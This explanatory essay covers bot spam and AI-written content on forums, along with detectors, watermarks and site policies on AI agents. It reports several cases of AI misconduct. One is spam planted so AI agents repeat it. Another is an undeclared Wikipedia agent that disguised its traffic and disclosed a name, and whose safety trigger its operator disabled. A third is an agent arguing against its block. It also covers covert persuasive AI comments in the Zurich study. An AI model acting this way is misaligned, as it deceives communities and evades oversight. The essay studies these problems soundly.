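The discussion so far assumes that votes come from readers, but people could buy votes long before they could generate posts. The Hustle's *#Fakecomments* describes how Forbes writer Jay McGregor spent $200 on fake accounts and upvotes to lift invented news stories to the top of influential subreddits. One random upvote has a measurable effect, so several should have a larger one, as *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015) warns after an experiment much like Glenski and Weninger's.

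In the invented example, suppose that bots push 100 worthless posts to the top of the queue of 600. Readers spend 1,000 of their 3,000 looks on those posts, which leaves enough to judge only 200 of the other 500. Even if readers reject all 100 fakes, they now find about 12 of the 30 good posts instead of 15.

Digg, a site where members submit links and vote on them, closed in March 2026 partly because its managers no longer trusted its votes. Kevin Rose launched it in 2004, and it once drew around 40 million visitors a month, according to Singh's *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge*. Reddit later took its place. In 2025 Rose and Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian bought Digg back, and opened the new version to the public on 14 January 2026. iPhone in Canada's *Digg Makes a Comeback* (2026) describes public moderation logs, an open ranking algorithm and zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic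 method that lets people prove something about themselves without revealing the underlying information.

Digg's founders had expected bots. Rose said there would be no "silver bullet" and planned to combine several signs of trust, according to Slashdot's *Digg Launches Its New Reddit Rival To the Public* (2026). For example, the app might detect that members had attended the same meetup. Digg also considered asking people to prove they owned a product before they joined a community about it, according to 9to5Mac's *Digg shuts down two months after highly anticipated return*.

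On 13 March, Digg replaced its site with a letter from its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, titled *A Hard Reset, and What Comes Next* (2026). Mezzell wrote that search spammers had noticed at once that Digg "still carried meaningful Google link authority". Google treats links from an established site as a sign that a page matters, so a link on Digg could raise a spammer's page in the search results even if no Digg member clicked it. Automated accounts arrived within hours. Digg banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors, but Mezzell wrote that none of it was enough. In his view, a community site loses its foundation when its votes and comments can't be trusted.

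Mezzell also blamed the market, saying that people were loyal to the communities they already had elsewhere and that Digg had underestimated how hard it would be to move them. Digg's post announcing the layoffs, which the news site Daily Dot quotes, mentioned only this cause, saying that the company had not found "the right product-market fit yet". Under Slashdot's *Digg Relaunch Fails* (2026), one commenter complained about having to enter an emailed code at every login, and another, who had paid $5 for early access, complained of hearing nothing from Digg about the closure. A former member writing on the blog Set Side B agreed that bots had been a problem but also came to resent Digg's own AI-written summaries.

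It's hard to say how much of the failure was due to bots. Mezzell gave no figure for the share of votes that were fake, and a company has an obvious reason to blame an attack rather than a lack of users. But bots and a lack of users also make each other worse. A thousand fake votes a day would hardly matter on a site where members cast a million, but could decide the front page where they cast two thousand. Digg had the name and search ranking of a large site but the membership of a new one, so it was unusually attractive to spammers and unusually easy for them to swamp. Its closure is therefore more of a warning for new forums than for Reddit or Hacker News.

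Digg came back in May as an AI news aggregator. It follows 1,000 researchers, investors and other prominent people, chosen based on their connections on X, according to Engadget's *Digg is back again, this time to aggregate AI news*. Rose did not explain how the site would keep bots out, but choosing whom to follow at least gives newly registered accounts less influence over what appears.

### Why companies plant recommendations

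Spammers used Digg to get search links, but on Reddit they increasingly want chatbots to mention them. OpenAI and Google's parent company have deals to draw on Reddit's content, and their chatbots often cite the site because it has a reputation for candid opinions, according to Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026).

A planted comment therefore needs few human readers, and it may not need to be long. Koebler has also reported on research in which 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Quora were enough to make AI agents repeat spam fairly consistently. Downvotes are a weak defence because members have to notice a comment before they can vote it down. The moderators of r/biohackers banned new posts about peptides and hormone therapy. They said that companies seeking chatbot mentions, growing interest in peptides and heavy use of AI had together put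 pressure on the quality of posts.

It isn't clear whether such spam is growing. Reddit caught about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in early 2026, but it attributes the rise in detections mainly to better tools, according to CFi.CN's *Reddit用AI严打营销垃圾 每日捕获2.5万帖* (2026). The report also says some marketers are now setting up their own specialised communities. This could let them avoid volunteer moderation altogether, since whoever creates a subreddit can moderate it.

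In *Does Reddit have an astroturfing problem?*, Vijeh looked for traces of paid recommendations in six subreddits about knives. Astroturfing means passing off a paid campaign as the views of ordinary people. One vendor Vijeh found charges $9.99 for a comment or $699.99 for a hundred, posted from what it calls real, aged accounts. Another says it prepares its accounts for weeks before they mention a brand. A model can write the comment for almost nothing, so buyers are presumably paying mostly for an account that looks established.

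Vijeh collected 51,129 comments and picked out the threads in which someone asked what to buy. Among the 987 people with at least ten comments, he identified the 49 accounts (5%) that named brands most often and most consistently. These accounts wrote about 166 of the 1,471 brand mentions in the buying threads, or 11.3%. To estimate the share expected by chance, he shuffled the authors' names among the mentions 1,000 times, which kept each account's total number of mentions the same but randomized the threads they appeared in. The 49 accounts' share then averaged 7.9%, about 50 fewer mentions than they actually wrote. For one brand, they wrote 31% of the mentions, against an expected 8%, though luck may explain part of that gap if he chose the brand because it stood out among many.

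An earlier version of the test, with about 800 mentions, found nothing. Vijeh had saved many threads before most of the recommendations arrived. A moderator who skims new threads would also see them too early, and wouldn't have a thousand shuffles to compare them with.

The counts can't show whether anyone paid for a recommendation, or who did. Devoted fans, or a knife maker's employees posting in their spare time, would leave the same pattern, and the 49 accounts may simply belong to fans. Vijeh had expected hired accounts to be young and to post mostly about knives, but the 49 had histories averaging four and a half years and 66 subreddits, much like a comparison group. This is evidence against a cheap campaign with new accounts, but weaker evidence against an expensive one, because the vendors advertise old accounts and a model can fill in years of comments about many other subjects.

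## Can readers, moderators or software tell what a machine wrote?

The best commercial detectors recognise a few hundred words of ordinary chatbot prose almost every time, and they rarely flag a person's writing of that length. Most forum comments are much shorter. On short text, free detectors do badly, some commercial ones make noticeably more mistakes, and most people do little better than chance.

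### How detectors work

A classifier is a model that developers train on many examples of human and machine-generated text, each labelled with its origin. It picks up whatever differences separate the two sets, and it can fail on writing unlike its examples. The commercial detectors Pangram and Originality.ai work this way. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple classifier on Czech news, magazines and books, plus matching texts from GPT-4o. It wrongly flagged 1% of human texts of the same kind, but 80% of thesis abstracts that students had written before ChatGPT existed. La Cava and colleagues avoided classifiers in their Reddit study partly because developers usually train them on news or essays, not conversation.

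Statistical detectors don't need labelled examples for training. They use an existing language model to measure how predictable the wording is, because chatbots tend to choose likely words more often than people do. Fast-DetectGPT, which Ibrahim and Zaki also used on Reddit, goes through a text one token at a time. At each position, the language model gives a probability for every token that could come next. The detector takes the logarithm of the probability of the token the writer used. It then subtracts the average it would expect if the model had picked the token at random according to its own probabilities. Finally, it adds up these differences and divides by their expected spread:

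score = (sum of actual log-probabilities − sum of expected log-probabilities) / √(sum of variances)

Suppose that at one point in a sentence the model gives "the" a probability of 70%, "a" 20% and "its" 10%. The expected log-probability is −0.8. "The" has a log-probability of −0.4, which is 0.4 above the expected value, and "its" has −2.3, which is 1.5 below it. A text full of likely choices therefore scores high. A text four times as long with the same kind of choices scores twice as high, because the top of the fraction grows fourfold and the square root only doubles.

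Watermarks require the cooperation of the company that makes the model. In one common design, a secret key splits the vocabulary at each step into favoured words and the rest, and the model chooses favoured words slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count them. The count is more reliable in longer comments. If half of a person's words would be favoured by chance and a watermarked model uses 60%, a 20-word comment from the model would have 12 favoured words, and a person would use 12 or more about a quarter of the time. A 200-word comment would have 120, which a person would reach only about 0.3% of the time.

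An advantage of watermarks is that their false positive rate can be calculated without a sample of human writing. But a text without a watermark may still come from a model whose maker doesn't add them. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not released a watermarking tool to the public. The company said it was wary of stigmatising people who rely on AI to improve their writing, such as non-native speakers of English.

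### Why short comments are hard

Statistical detectors and watermark checks both add up small pieces of evidence, so they need enough words. In *How Short Is Too Short?*, Janga and Zhan (2026) measured how many, using passages from Wikipedia, news stories and Amazon reviews, along with text from two small open models. For Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two language models, they chose a cut-off meant to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens. The same cut-off flagged 17% of human passages at 50 tokens and 29% at 10.

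The average Binoculars score for human writing was the same at every length, but the scores of short passages varied more, so more of them crossed the cut-off and were wrongly classified as machine-written. Similarly, 70% heads is fairly common in ten coin tosses but almost impossible in two hundred.

Giving each text length its own cut-off brings the false positive rate back to about 5%, but the detector then misses most short generated texts. Binoculars caught 11% of generated text at 10 tokens, 22% at 50 and 59% at 200. A simpler detector that averages the log-probabilities would need about 1,100 tokens to catch 80%. The length needed is inversely proportional to the square of the gap between the average human and machine scores, so if a new model's writing halves that gap, the detector needs four times as much text.

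Janga and Zhan propose that detection software should report "insufficient evidence at this length" when it can't catch enough generated text to be useful. When they required detectors to catch at least half of the generated text, only Binoculars at 200 tokens still returned a verdict. This rule seems sensible for forums, though it would leave most comments without a verdict.

### Accuracy on comments and reviews

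*Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on Reddit and Telegram messages averaging about 150 characters. Given one human and one machine-generated message, the detectors Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT picked out the machine-generated one about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers that the researchers trained on such messages were right 96–97% of the time. This fell to about 72% on posts from real Twitter bots, which were not in the training data.

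Judging a whole account is easier than judging a single message. When the researchers averaged the scores of 20 messages from each account, one of their classifiers gave a bot a higher score than a person about 97% of the time. But these bots had revealed in their own posts that they were bots, and they predate today's models, so current ones are probably harder to detect. The researchers advise against using their classifiers for automated bans.

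Ibrahim and Zaki's tests on Reddit also show that longer text is easier to detect. Fast-DetectGPT scored a generated post above a human one 88–97% of the time, depending on the model that wrote it. Comments were harder, and not only those by GLM-5.2. For Fast-DetectGPT, the figure was 59% and 66% with two older models, and 79% with GPT-4o. Binoculars did better, with 94% for GPT-4o and 85% for Claude Sonnet 4.

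*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that commercial detectors do much better on short product reviews. It tested them on Amazon reviews of about 80 words that people had written before 2020, and on matching reviews written by four AI models. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the human reviews and missed no more than 0.5% of any model's. GPTZero, which measures how surprising the words are and how much that varies, wrongly flagged 2.4% and missed up to 5%. An older open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa wrongly flagged 31%.

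These results are close to best-case because Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same texts they tested it on. Pangram's best cut-off, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.0077 for Amazon reviews and 1.0 for novels. To find the right cut-off for a particular forum, a moderator would need a sample of comments already known to be human-written or machine-written.

### Newer models and edited text

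Detectors can still identify ordinary chatbot prose from new models. The research group Epoch AI ran the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on passages of about 500 words. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human passages, and Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. When Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote from a simple request, no detector missed more than 2 of 297 passages. When the models wrote in a particular author's style, the detectors missed 10–18%. A detector that makes no errors on 495 human passages could still have a false positive rate of up to about 0.6%, which would mean about 6,000 wrongly flagged comments for every million that people write.

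Detection software is less reliable on unusual kinds of writing. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) had leading models rewrite passages of mathematical papers. From the extracted text, Pangram 4 detected 69% of the ordinary paragraphs and 32% of the proofs. Fast-DetectGPT caught less than 1% of either at a cut-off that wrongly flags one human passage in a thousand. A text classifier that the researchers trained on such passages caught 92% of the paragraphs and 88% of the proofs, so much of the problem was a lack of suitable training examples.

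Edited text is hard to classify because some of the wording is the person's and some is the model's. Some detectors have a "mixed" verdict for it, but this is less reliable than a plain "AI" verdict. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed and lower-confidence verdicts as AI use.

Detectors can also disagree about the same text. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compares the verdicts of Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 news articles. Of the 500 that Pangram called AI-generated, GPTZero classed 108 as human, even though the researchers counted GPTZero's mixed verdicts as AI. Nobody knows which detector was right about those 108. A site that bars AI editing, as Hacker News does, would have to rely on the verdicts most open to dispute.

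### How many flags are wrong

Suppose 50 of a forum's 1,000 comments are generated. A detector that catches 90% of generated comments and wrongly flags 1% of human ones would, on average, flag 45 comments correctly and 9.5 wrongly, so a moderator who banned everyone it flagged would be wrong about 17% of the time.

The table applies the same calculation to measured error rates, again assuming that 50 of every 1,000 comments are generated. For the reviews, the share caught is an average over the four AI models.

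| Detector and text | Share caught | Human text wrongly flagged | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars, 50 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | 22% | 4.9% | 11 | 46 | 81% |
| Binoculars, 200 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | 59% | 6.8% | 30 | 65 | 69% |
| GPTZero, Amazon reviews (Jabarian and Imas) | 97% | 2.4% | 48 | 23 | 32% |
| Originality.ai, Amazon reviews (Jabarian and Imas) | 99% | 1.7% | 50 | 16 | 25% |
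| Pangram, Amazon reviews (Jabarian and Imas) | 99.6% | 0.5% | 50 | 5 | 9% |

The last three rows are for Amazon reviews, so they probably overstate how well the detectors would work on forum comments. Even so, the choice of detector makes a large difference. A moderator could reasonably use Pangram's flags to decide which comments to read first, but most of Binoculars' flags on short comments would be false alarms.

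An average error rate can hide a much higher one for some members. Suppose the detector that catches 90% of generated comments wrongly flags 10% of the human-written comments from one group. Among 1,000 comments from that group, with the same 50 generated, it makes 45 right flags and 95 wrong ones, so about 68% of its flags are wrong. If this group writes a tenth of the forum's comments, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of everyone else's human-written comments, then per 1,000 comments across the forum it wrongly flags 9.5 from the group and about 8.6 from everyone else. The group receives more than half of the false accusations, although the site's overall false positive rate is below 2%.

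### Can individual readers tell?

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to distinguish AI-generated content from human work. Of the 24 results on text, only two were clearly better than chance. In one, Hungarian readers correctly identified whether a person or AI wrote short narratives 66% of the time. In the other, people in a text conversation were right 85% of the time when told that their partner might be a chatbot, and 52% when not told. In a study of social media posts, 565 people did about as well as chance at judging whether accounts were bots.

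The count of two slightly understates people's ability, because Ramos treated each judge as one observation, so small studies could hardly ever show results clearly better than chance. In one small study, two experienced raters of university applications identified generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but two people are too few to pass the test.

Light editing is even harder to notice. Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, showed 214 people LinkedIn-style posts, some of which an AI model had revised. The readers judged correctly 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume a person had written the post. On average, they rated the revised posts no less trustworthy. This supports the point made on Hacker News that readers complain about the AI edits they notice and miss many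 others.

Some readers identify machine-written text much more accurately than others. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether a human or a machine wrote each of 300 non-fiction articles and to explain their decisions. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong about only one article. These five relied on particular words, but also on subtler features. Brief training doesn't seem to produce the same skill, since earlier attempts at training raised accuracy only to about 55%, according to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026).

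A forum could therefore benefit from experienced judges, but it would first need to identify them, and people's confidence is a poor guide to their skill. The judges here read articles, which are much longer than a typical comment, and five people can't read everything posted on a busy site.

### When groups of readers succeed and fail

On r/RealOrAI, a subreddit where members judge whether images, videos and audio clips are real, some people post items whose origin they already know. A bot waits 12 hours, summarises the comments as a score and publishes the answer. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) compared the group's verdict with the answer for 285 of these posts. The group was right 72% of the time, compared with 58% for calling everything real.

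Members mostly erred by mistaking real items for AI-generated ones. They recognised 80% of the AI-generated items but also called a third of the real ones AI. Over the year, they became more likely to call both kinds AI, and their overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The group did best when many members gave reasons. Elmas took the majority view among comments that gave both a verdict and an explanation. The majority was right on 85% of posts with four or more such comments, but on only 45% of posts with three. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from only 27 and 20 posts, respectively. The majority probably did worse with three comments because members lean towards calling posts AI, and two suspicious members are then enough to outvote a correct one.

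Most members pointed to details such as odd hands, blurred objects or unnatural movement. Only 4% of the explanations came from someone who had looked for the original source, but 21% of the bot's summaries mentioned such evidence. One person who finds the original photograph can settle a question that many others could not settle by examining visual details.

These findings concern media and may not apply to text. A comment written for a particular thread usually has no earlier source, so readers lack the most useful kind of evidence. If a forum's readers had the same error rates as r/RealOrAI, and 50 of 1,000 comments were generated, they would correctly identify 40 of those and wrongly accuse about 315 human-written comments. Members of r/RealOrAI choose items as a challenge, so ordinary posts may be easier to judge. Even so, the calculation is a good reason not to let readers' suspicions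 decide who gets banned.

### Who is falsely accused, and what follows

Accusations of using AI have become more common on AskHistorians, and they are rarely aimed at bots. Gilbert writes that the accused are often real people with expertise, and one was a famous historian who had long taken part in the community. Many have disabilities or are learning English, especially people from former Commonwealth countries. The moderators remove all public accusations, but they have also wrongly accused people and banned some real members as bots. Gilbert has seen people get upset and then withdraw from the community.

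AskHistorians allows some use of AI and has an appeals system. Appeals can help because they bring in evidence that a detector doesn't have. A historian can explain why a source is reliable or answer a follow-up question, and a moderator who knows the period can judge the reply. But appeals can also create a lot of work for volunteers. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human comments and every wrongly flagged member appealed, moderators would have about ten cases per 1,000 human comments, plus any appeals from people who were rightly flagged. Appeals also don't help people who leave without appealing, so it is safer for moderators to ask privately before they ban anyone.

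The concern about people writing in a second language goes back to a 2023 test by Liang and colleagues. Seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of 91 English exam essays by Chinese students, but only 5% of 88 essays by American eighth-graders. This is probably because a smaller vocabulary makes wording more predictable. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that detectors flagged the American essays more often when their vocabulary was simplified.

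Later results are more mixed. Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech and found no systematic bias against non-native writers in three kinds of detector. Non-native writers' essays were less predictable than native pupils' essays, because grammatical errors are hard for a language model to predict and are easy to make in Czech. Whether such errors outweigh the predictability of a small vocabulary seems to depend on the language and the writer's skill, so the Czech result doesn't show that English detectors have become fair.

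*Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 free detectors on English academic manuscripts by non-native speakers. Among manuscripts from before ChatGPT, Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT 25% and a RoBERTa classifier 93%. After native speakers professionally edited the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 32%, but that of a classifier called MAGE fell from 17% to 8%. These opposite effects suggest that clumsy English was not the only cause of the false flags.

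Park and colleagues had no comparison group of native writers, so their figures show that detectors react to style but don't measure bias against non-native speakers. The data came from Wordvice, an editing company that employs one of the researchers. The manuscripts were also long, with a median of 950 words.

Some later detectors clearly do better on essays and papers, but there is little evidence that they are fair on short comments. Chambers and Kelley recount that the detection company Turnitin reported a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words. Most forum comments are that short. A forum with many international members should therefore test a detector on those members' older posts before relying on it.

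Chambers and Kelley also looked at autistic writers, who have complained of being falsely accused of using AI. They ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts, and it flagged 1.9% of posts from autism communities and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut longer posts to exactly 300 words, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant but small, and some of the later posts could be machine-generated. The detector is also too old to show how current detectors treat autistic writers.

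### Why projects are harder to judge

The author of a comment can choose almost every word, but code has to follow the rules of a programming language and do a particular job. Two programmers and an agent fixing the same bug may all write the same three lines, which then contain no evidence of who wrote them. The lack of choice also limits watermarks, since a model can't favour one word over another when only one will work.

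Mathematical writing is partly comparable to code because both use strict notation. Huang and colleagues found that machine-written passages became harder to detect as the share of formulas increased, but their detector still caught over 80% of proofs made up mostly of formulas. In a large program, the author also chooses the names, the comments and how to divide the code into files, so a classifier trained on code might find some signs of a model. But many programmers use automatic formatters and copy standard examples, which would make their work look more uniform.

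The look of a project's page is also weak evidence, as Krebs's scoring of Show HN pages showed. The written description is weak evidence as well. If a developer with limited English asks a chatbot to write the announcement, a detector may correctly flag the text, but that doesn't prove the project is vibe-coded.

Asking the poster about a project can reveal more than looking at it. A person who designed a program can usually explain why it stores data in a certain way or what happens when a file is missing. Someone who has never read the code may struggle, though they could paste in a model's answer. Good answers show whether someone can take responsibility for the program, which may matter more to people deciding whether to install it than who typed the code. They can't settle who typed it, since a careful programmer can understand a program that an agent wrote.

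## Should bots be admitted as members, and can a site check who is human?

Neither software nor readers can reliably tell whether a person or a machine wrote a short comment, so a site may do better to judge accounts instead. It can let automated accounts join openly, or it can try to check that a person is behind each account. Wikipedia has long admitted bots, but only for narrow tasks and with a named person responsible for each. Checking for people can make it expensive to run many accounts, but no such check shows who wrote a post.

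### Why a site might admit bots

Many sites already rely on a few bots, such as whoishiring on Hacker News, the answer bot on r/RealOrAI, and the bots that undo vandalism on Wikipedia. Members have little reason to mind them, because each does one predictable job under a name they recognise.

A broader argument is that a site should judge a contribution on its merits, regardless of who or what made it. An agent called Tom argued this after Wikipedia's editors blocked its account, TomWikiAssist, in March 2026. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* quotes a blog post in which Tom said that it had chosen its own articles and that its edits "cited verifiable sources". The crabby-rathbun account made a similar argument in February, when it accused the matplotlib maintainer Scott Shambaugh of prejudice for closing its pull request.

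The argument works best where people can check the contribution itself. A maintainer can measure whether a change to a charting library makes it faster, for example. But Shambaugh had closed the request because the project was keeping that task for human contributors. Open-source projects often set aside easy tasks for newcomers to learn on, and some of those newcomers later become maintainers, so the same code is worth less to a project if an agent supplies it.

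It is even harder to judge a post without considering who wrote it on a forum where people share experience. "This knee brace worked for me" is useful advice from a runner but worthless from a bot, because a bot can't have worn the brace.

The best practical argument for admitting bots is that it gives operators a reason to declare them. If a site blocks every bot it finds, an operator who declares a bot loses it at once, while an operator who hides one keeps it until somebody notices. A site that admits declared bots can also set limits on what they do. This only attracts operators whose bots the site would accept, since a company planting fake recommendations gains nothing by declaring its bots.

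### Why a site might refuse them

Unlike a human member, an agent can post all day without getting tired. Ilyas Lebleu, the Wikipedia editor who proposed the site's current guideline on AI writing, worries that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day", according to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. An agent that posts one comment every five minutes writes 288 a day, and a few dozen such agents could fill a mid-sized forum.

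If 200 members vote on a post and so do one operator's 300 agents, the result mostly reflects how the operator set up the agents. A site could avoid this, at very little loss, by letting declared bots post but not vote.

It is harder to say who is responsible for a bot's behavior than for a human member's. A person who behaves badly can lose an account with years of history and some standing among people they know. The operator of a banned bot can register another in minutes, and other members may never learn who the operator is. A site that admits bots therefore needs a rule that ties each one to a person. Wikipedia and the discussion forum LessWrong do this in different ways.

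### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia's bot policy, as it stood in 2024, applies to software that edits without a person deciding on each change. It sets a high standard because bots can edit far faster than people, each of their edits gets less scrutiny, and they can cause severe disruption if they go wrong.

The operator creates a separate account for the bot, usually with "Bot" at the end of its name, and identifies their own account prominently on the bot's user page. The operator then files a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often and how fast it will run, and whether a person will assist it. The request should link to discussions showing that other editors want the task done. The operator should also be an editor in good standing with experience in that kind of work.

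Members of the Bot Approvals Group, technically skilled volunteers whom the community has approved, examine the request. They typically allow a short trial, during which the operator must check the bot's edits and fix its mistakes. Other editors can comment on the results. If the group approves the task, a bureaucrat (a higher-ranking administrator) gives the account a "bot" flag. The flag relaxes some technical limits and hides the bot's edits from the default list of recent changes, so they don't bury everyone else's.

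Approval covers only the task in the request, so a completely new task usually needs a new request. Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval. Bots are normally limited to twenty edits a minute, which allows up to 28,800 a day. The operator remains responsible for the bot and has to answer other editors' questions politely and promptly.

This process is manageable because volunteers review a task once and the bot then repeats it thousands of times. If a bot replaces an outdated template with a current one, fifty good edits in a trial are strong evidence that the next fifty thousand will also be good. Fifty good comments from an agent would be much weaker evidence about its next comment, because each comment answers a different person on a different subject.

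The policy already excludes most work of that kind. It generally bars unsupervised bots from making changes that depend on context, such as correcting spelling and grammar, because nobody can foresee all the mistakes. An operator can get an exception by showing that no errors will occur, or if the community accepts a certain error rate, as it does for bots that revert vandalism. An agent that writes whole paragraphs makes context-dependent choices in every sentence. The scheme is therefore a good model for a forum that wants bots to post schedules or check links, but not for admitting agents as participants in discussion.

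Wikipedia's co-founder Jimmy Wales has suggested a role between the two, in which AI agents could alert editors to niche news they might otherwise miss, but not edit articles. He doesn't trust the output enough to allow that, according to AFP's *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. Having editors decide which alerts to act on would protect the articles, but many poor alerts would still use up editors' time.

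### How LessWrong ties an agent to a person

LessWrong, a forum where many members write about AI and reasoning, has no approval stage. As of late 2025, its policy allowed an agent to co-author the text and submit the post, but only if it worked with a person who put substantial thought, effort and time into the post and vouched for the result. The primary author had to be an existing human account.

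The policy's rough guideline for people who use AI for writing is to spend at least one minute per 50 words, and nearly all posts by agents fall under the same rules. A 1,000-word post should take its human author at least 20 minutes. Someone who spent an hour a day could publish no more than 3,000 words a day under the guideline, however fast the agent worked. In effect, this restores some of the effort that used to limit what people posted.

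Moderators can't see how long an author spent on a post, however, so they depend on authors' honesty and on the quality of the posts submitted. The requirement to vouch for a post is easier to enforce. If a post contains an invented reference, moderators don't need to know whether a model or a person invented it, because the human author has accepted responsibility for the post.

LessWrong makes one exception. An agent without a human collaborator may post if it has information that isn't widely known and believes, after thinking it through, that publishing the information would substantially improve humanity's chances of a good future. This applies even if someone would prefer to keep the information secret. Under the policy, the exception is more likely to apply to an agent that has no other copies, is at or beyond the known frontier of AI capability, and isn't publicly known to exist.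 An agent that is unsure can contact a moderator.

The exception is meant for something like an undisclosed AI system reporting a danger inside the company that built it. Whether a post qualifies is hard to check, since anyone could write one and attribute it to a secret model. Even a forum unusually interested in what AI systems might report has so far made only a very narrow exception for agents acting alone.

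### An agent that joined without asking

TomWikiAssist is an example of what happens when an operator ignores Wikipedia's process. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account began editing in early March 2026, mostly on AI safety and forecasting, and created several articles. Volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and raised the issue on 6 March. The agent then stated on its user page that it was an AI agent. It ran on Claude, Anthropic's language model, through OpenClaw, the program Willison suspected was behind crabby-rathbun.

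An editor posted a string of characters known to trigger a safety feature in Claude, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor blocked the account. Some days later, the blocking editor asked on the account's discussion page what the agent had been for. The agent answered at length and gave the full name of its supposed operator. An editor posted the string again, but it had no effect. An editor later found evidence in the agent's public code that the operator had changed it between the two attempts.

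The agent then wrote a complaint citing Wikipedia's rules on civility, harassment and personal attacks, and asked uninvolved editors to file it for the agent. Administrators also removed the agent's access to the discussion page. On its blog, the agent accepted the block, writing "I hadn't filed for approval, I was editing at scale, I got blocked. Fair", according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*. The agent objected to the questioning that followed the block.

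The damage to the encyclopedia was small, but several volunteers spent days on one account. The editors also found a gap in their rules. They usually spot an unapproved bot by its speed and volume, but this one edited at a human pace. The bot also disclosed a name, which was a problem because Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing an editor's identity, and nobody knew whether the name was real or whom to hold responsible for publishing it.

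Some editors wondered whether a person was pretending to be an agent. One replied that this made no difference to how they should respond. That seems right for blocking the account, since the edits broke the rules either way. Whether it was a person matters more for what happens next, because a person can decide to stop, whereas an agent may carry on until its operator intervenes.

On 19 March, editors reported another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. It had not declared itself, had ignored warnings, and had routed its connections through household internet addresses, making them look like those of ordinary users. The Wikipedian points out that neither account was hard to catch, so the cases can't show how many better-disguised agents are editing.

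### What happened on a forum built for agents

Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-style site meant only for agents. People may read it but are not supposed to post. Agents create communities called submolts, write posts and comments, vote and earn karma. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), an agent registers by verifying an API key (a secret code that lets a program use a service) and can link its account to a human operator.

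The site's homepage, which the same study reproduces, listed more than 2.8 million agents, 1.5 million posts and 12 million comments, or about one post for every two agents and four comments per agent. Even if no agent posted twice, at least 1.3 million had never posted, so the number of registrations greatly overstates the size of the community.

The agents that did take part adjusted to the site. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, followed 148,000 of them for a month and found that they responded strongly to social rewards. Agents in a given community converged on its norms and enforced them across community boundaries. This is mildly encouraging for a forum that wants declared bots to follow local customs, but an agent that responds to upvotes will produce whatever gets upvotes, which may be confident or flattering answers rather than correct ones.

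*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports an analysis of agents' votes on Moltbook in which the top tenth of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than in human social systems. The figure doesn't show why upvotes were so concentrated, and a few operators manipulating votes could produce the same pattern.

It is also unclear how much of this activity came from agents acting on their own. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as having no human users in the interaction loop. But the security company Wiz reported that an exposed database had revealed millions of API keys. Its article, cited in *Form Without Function* (2026), calls Moltbook a network "any human can control" in its title. Somebody with an agent's key could post as that agent, and an operator can tell an agent what to write.

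*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) asks whether posting on Moltbook was meaningfully social or "largely an as-if performance". The more practical lesson for other forums may be that Moltbook wanted to keep people out rather than bots, and couldn't solve that problem either, because an account's behaviour didn't prove that a machine was behind it. The technology company Meta bought the site in March 2026.

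### The Zurich experiment and other undeclared accounts

In the best-known case of undeclared machine-generated comments, University of Zurich researchers posted generated replies on r/changemyview for months as part of a study. The subreddit's moderators disclosed this in April 2025. Members of r/changemyview post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards its author a "delta".

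The researchers posted more than 1,700 comments from several accounts. Some came from a model given only the post. Others were personalised using a second model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. A third set came from a model trained on past replies that had earned deltas. According to the researchers' draft, about 17% of the replies based only on the post, 18% of the personalised ones and 9% of those from the model trained on past replies earned a delta, against about 3% of human replies. The draft describes these rates as "between three and six times higher than the human baseline", in a sentence quoted by Social Media Today.

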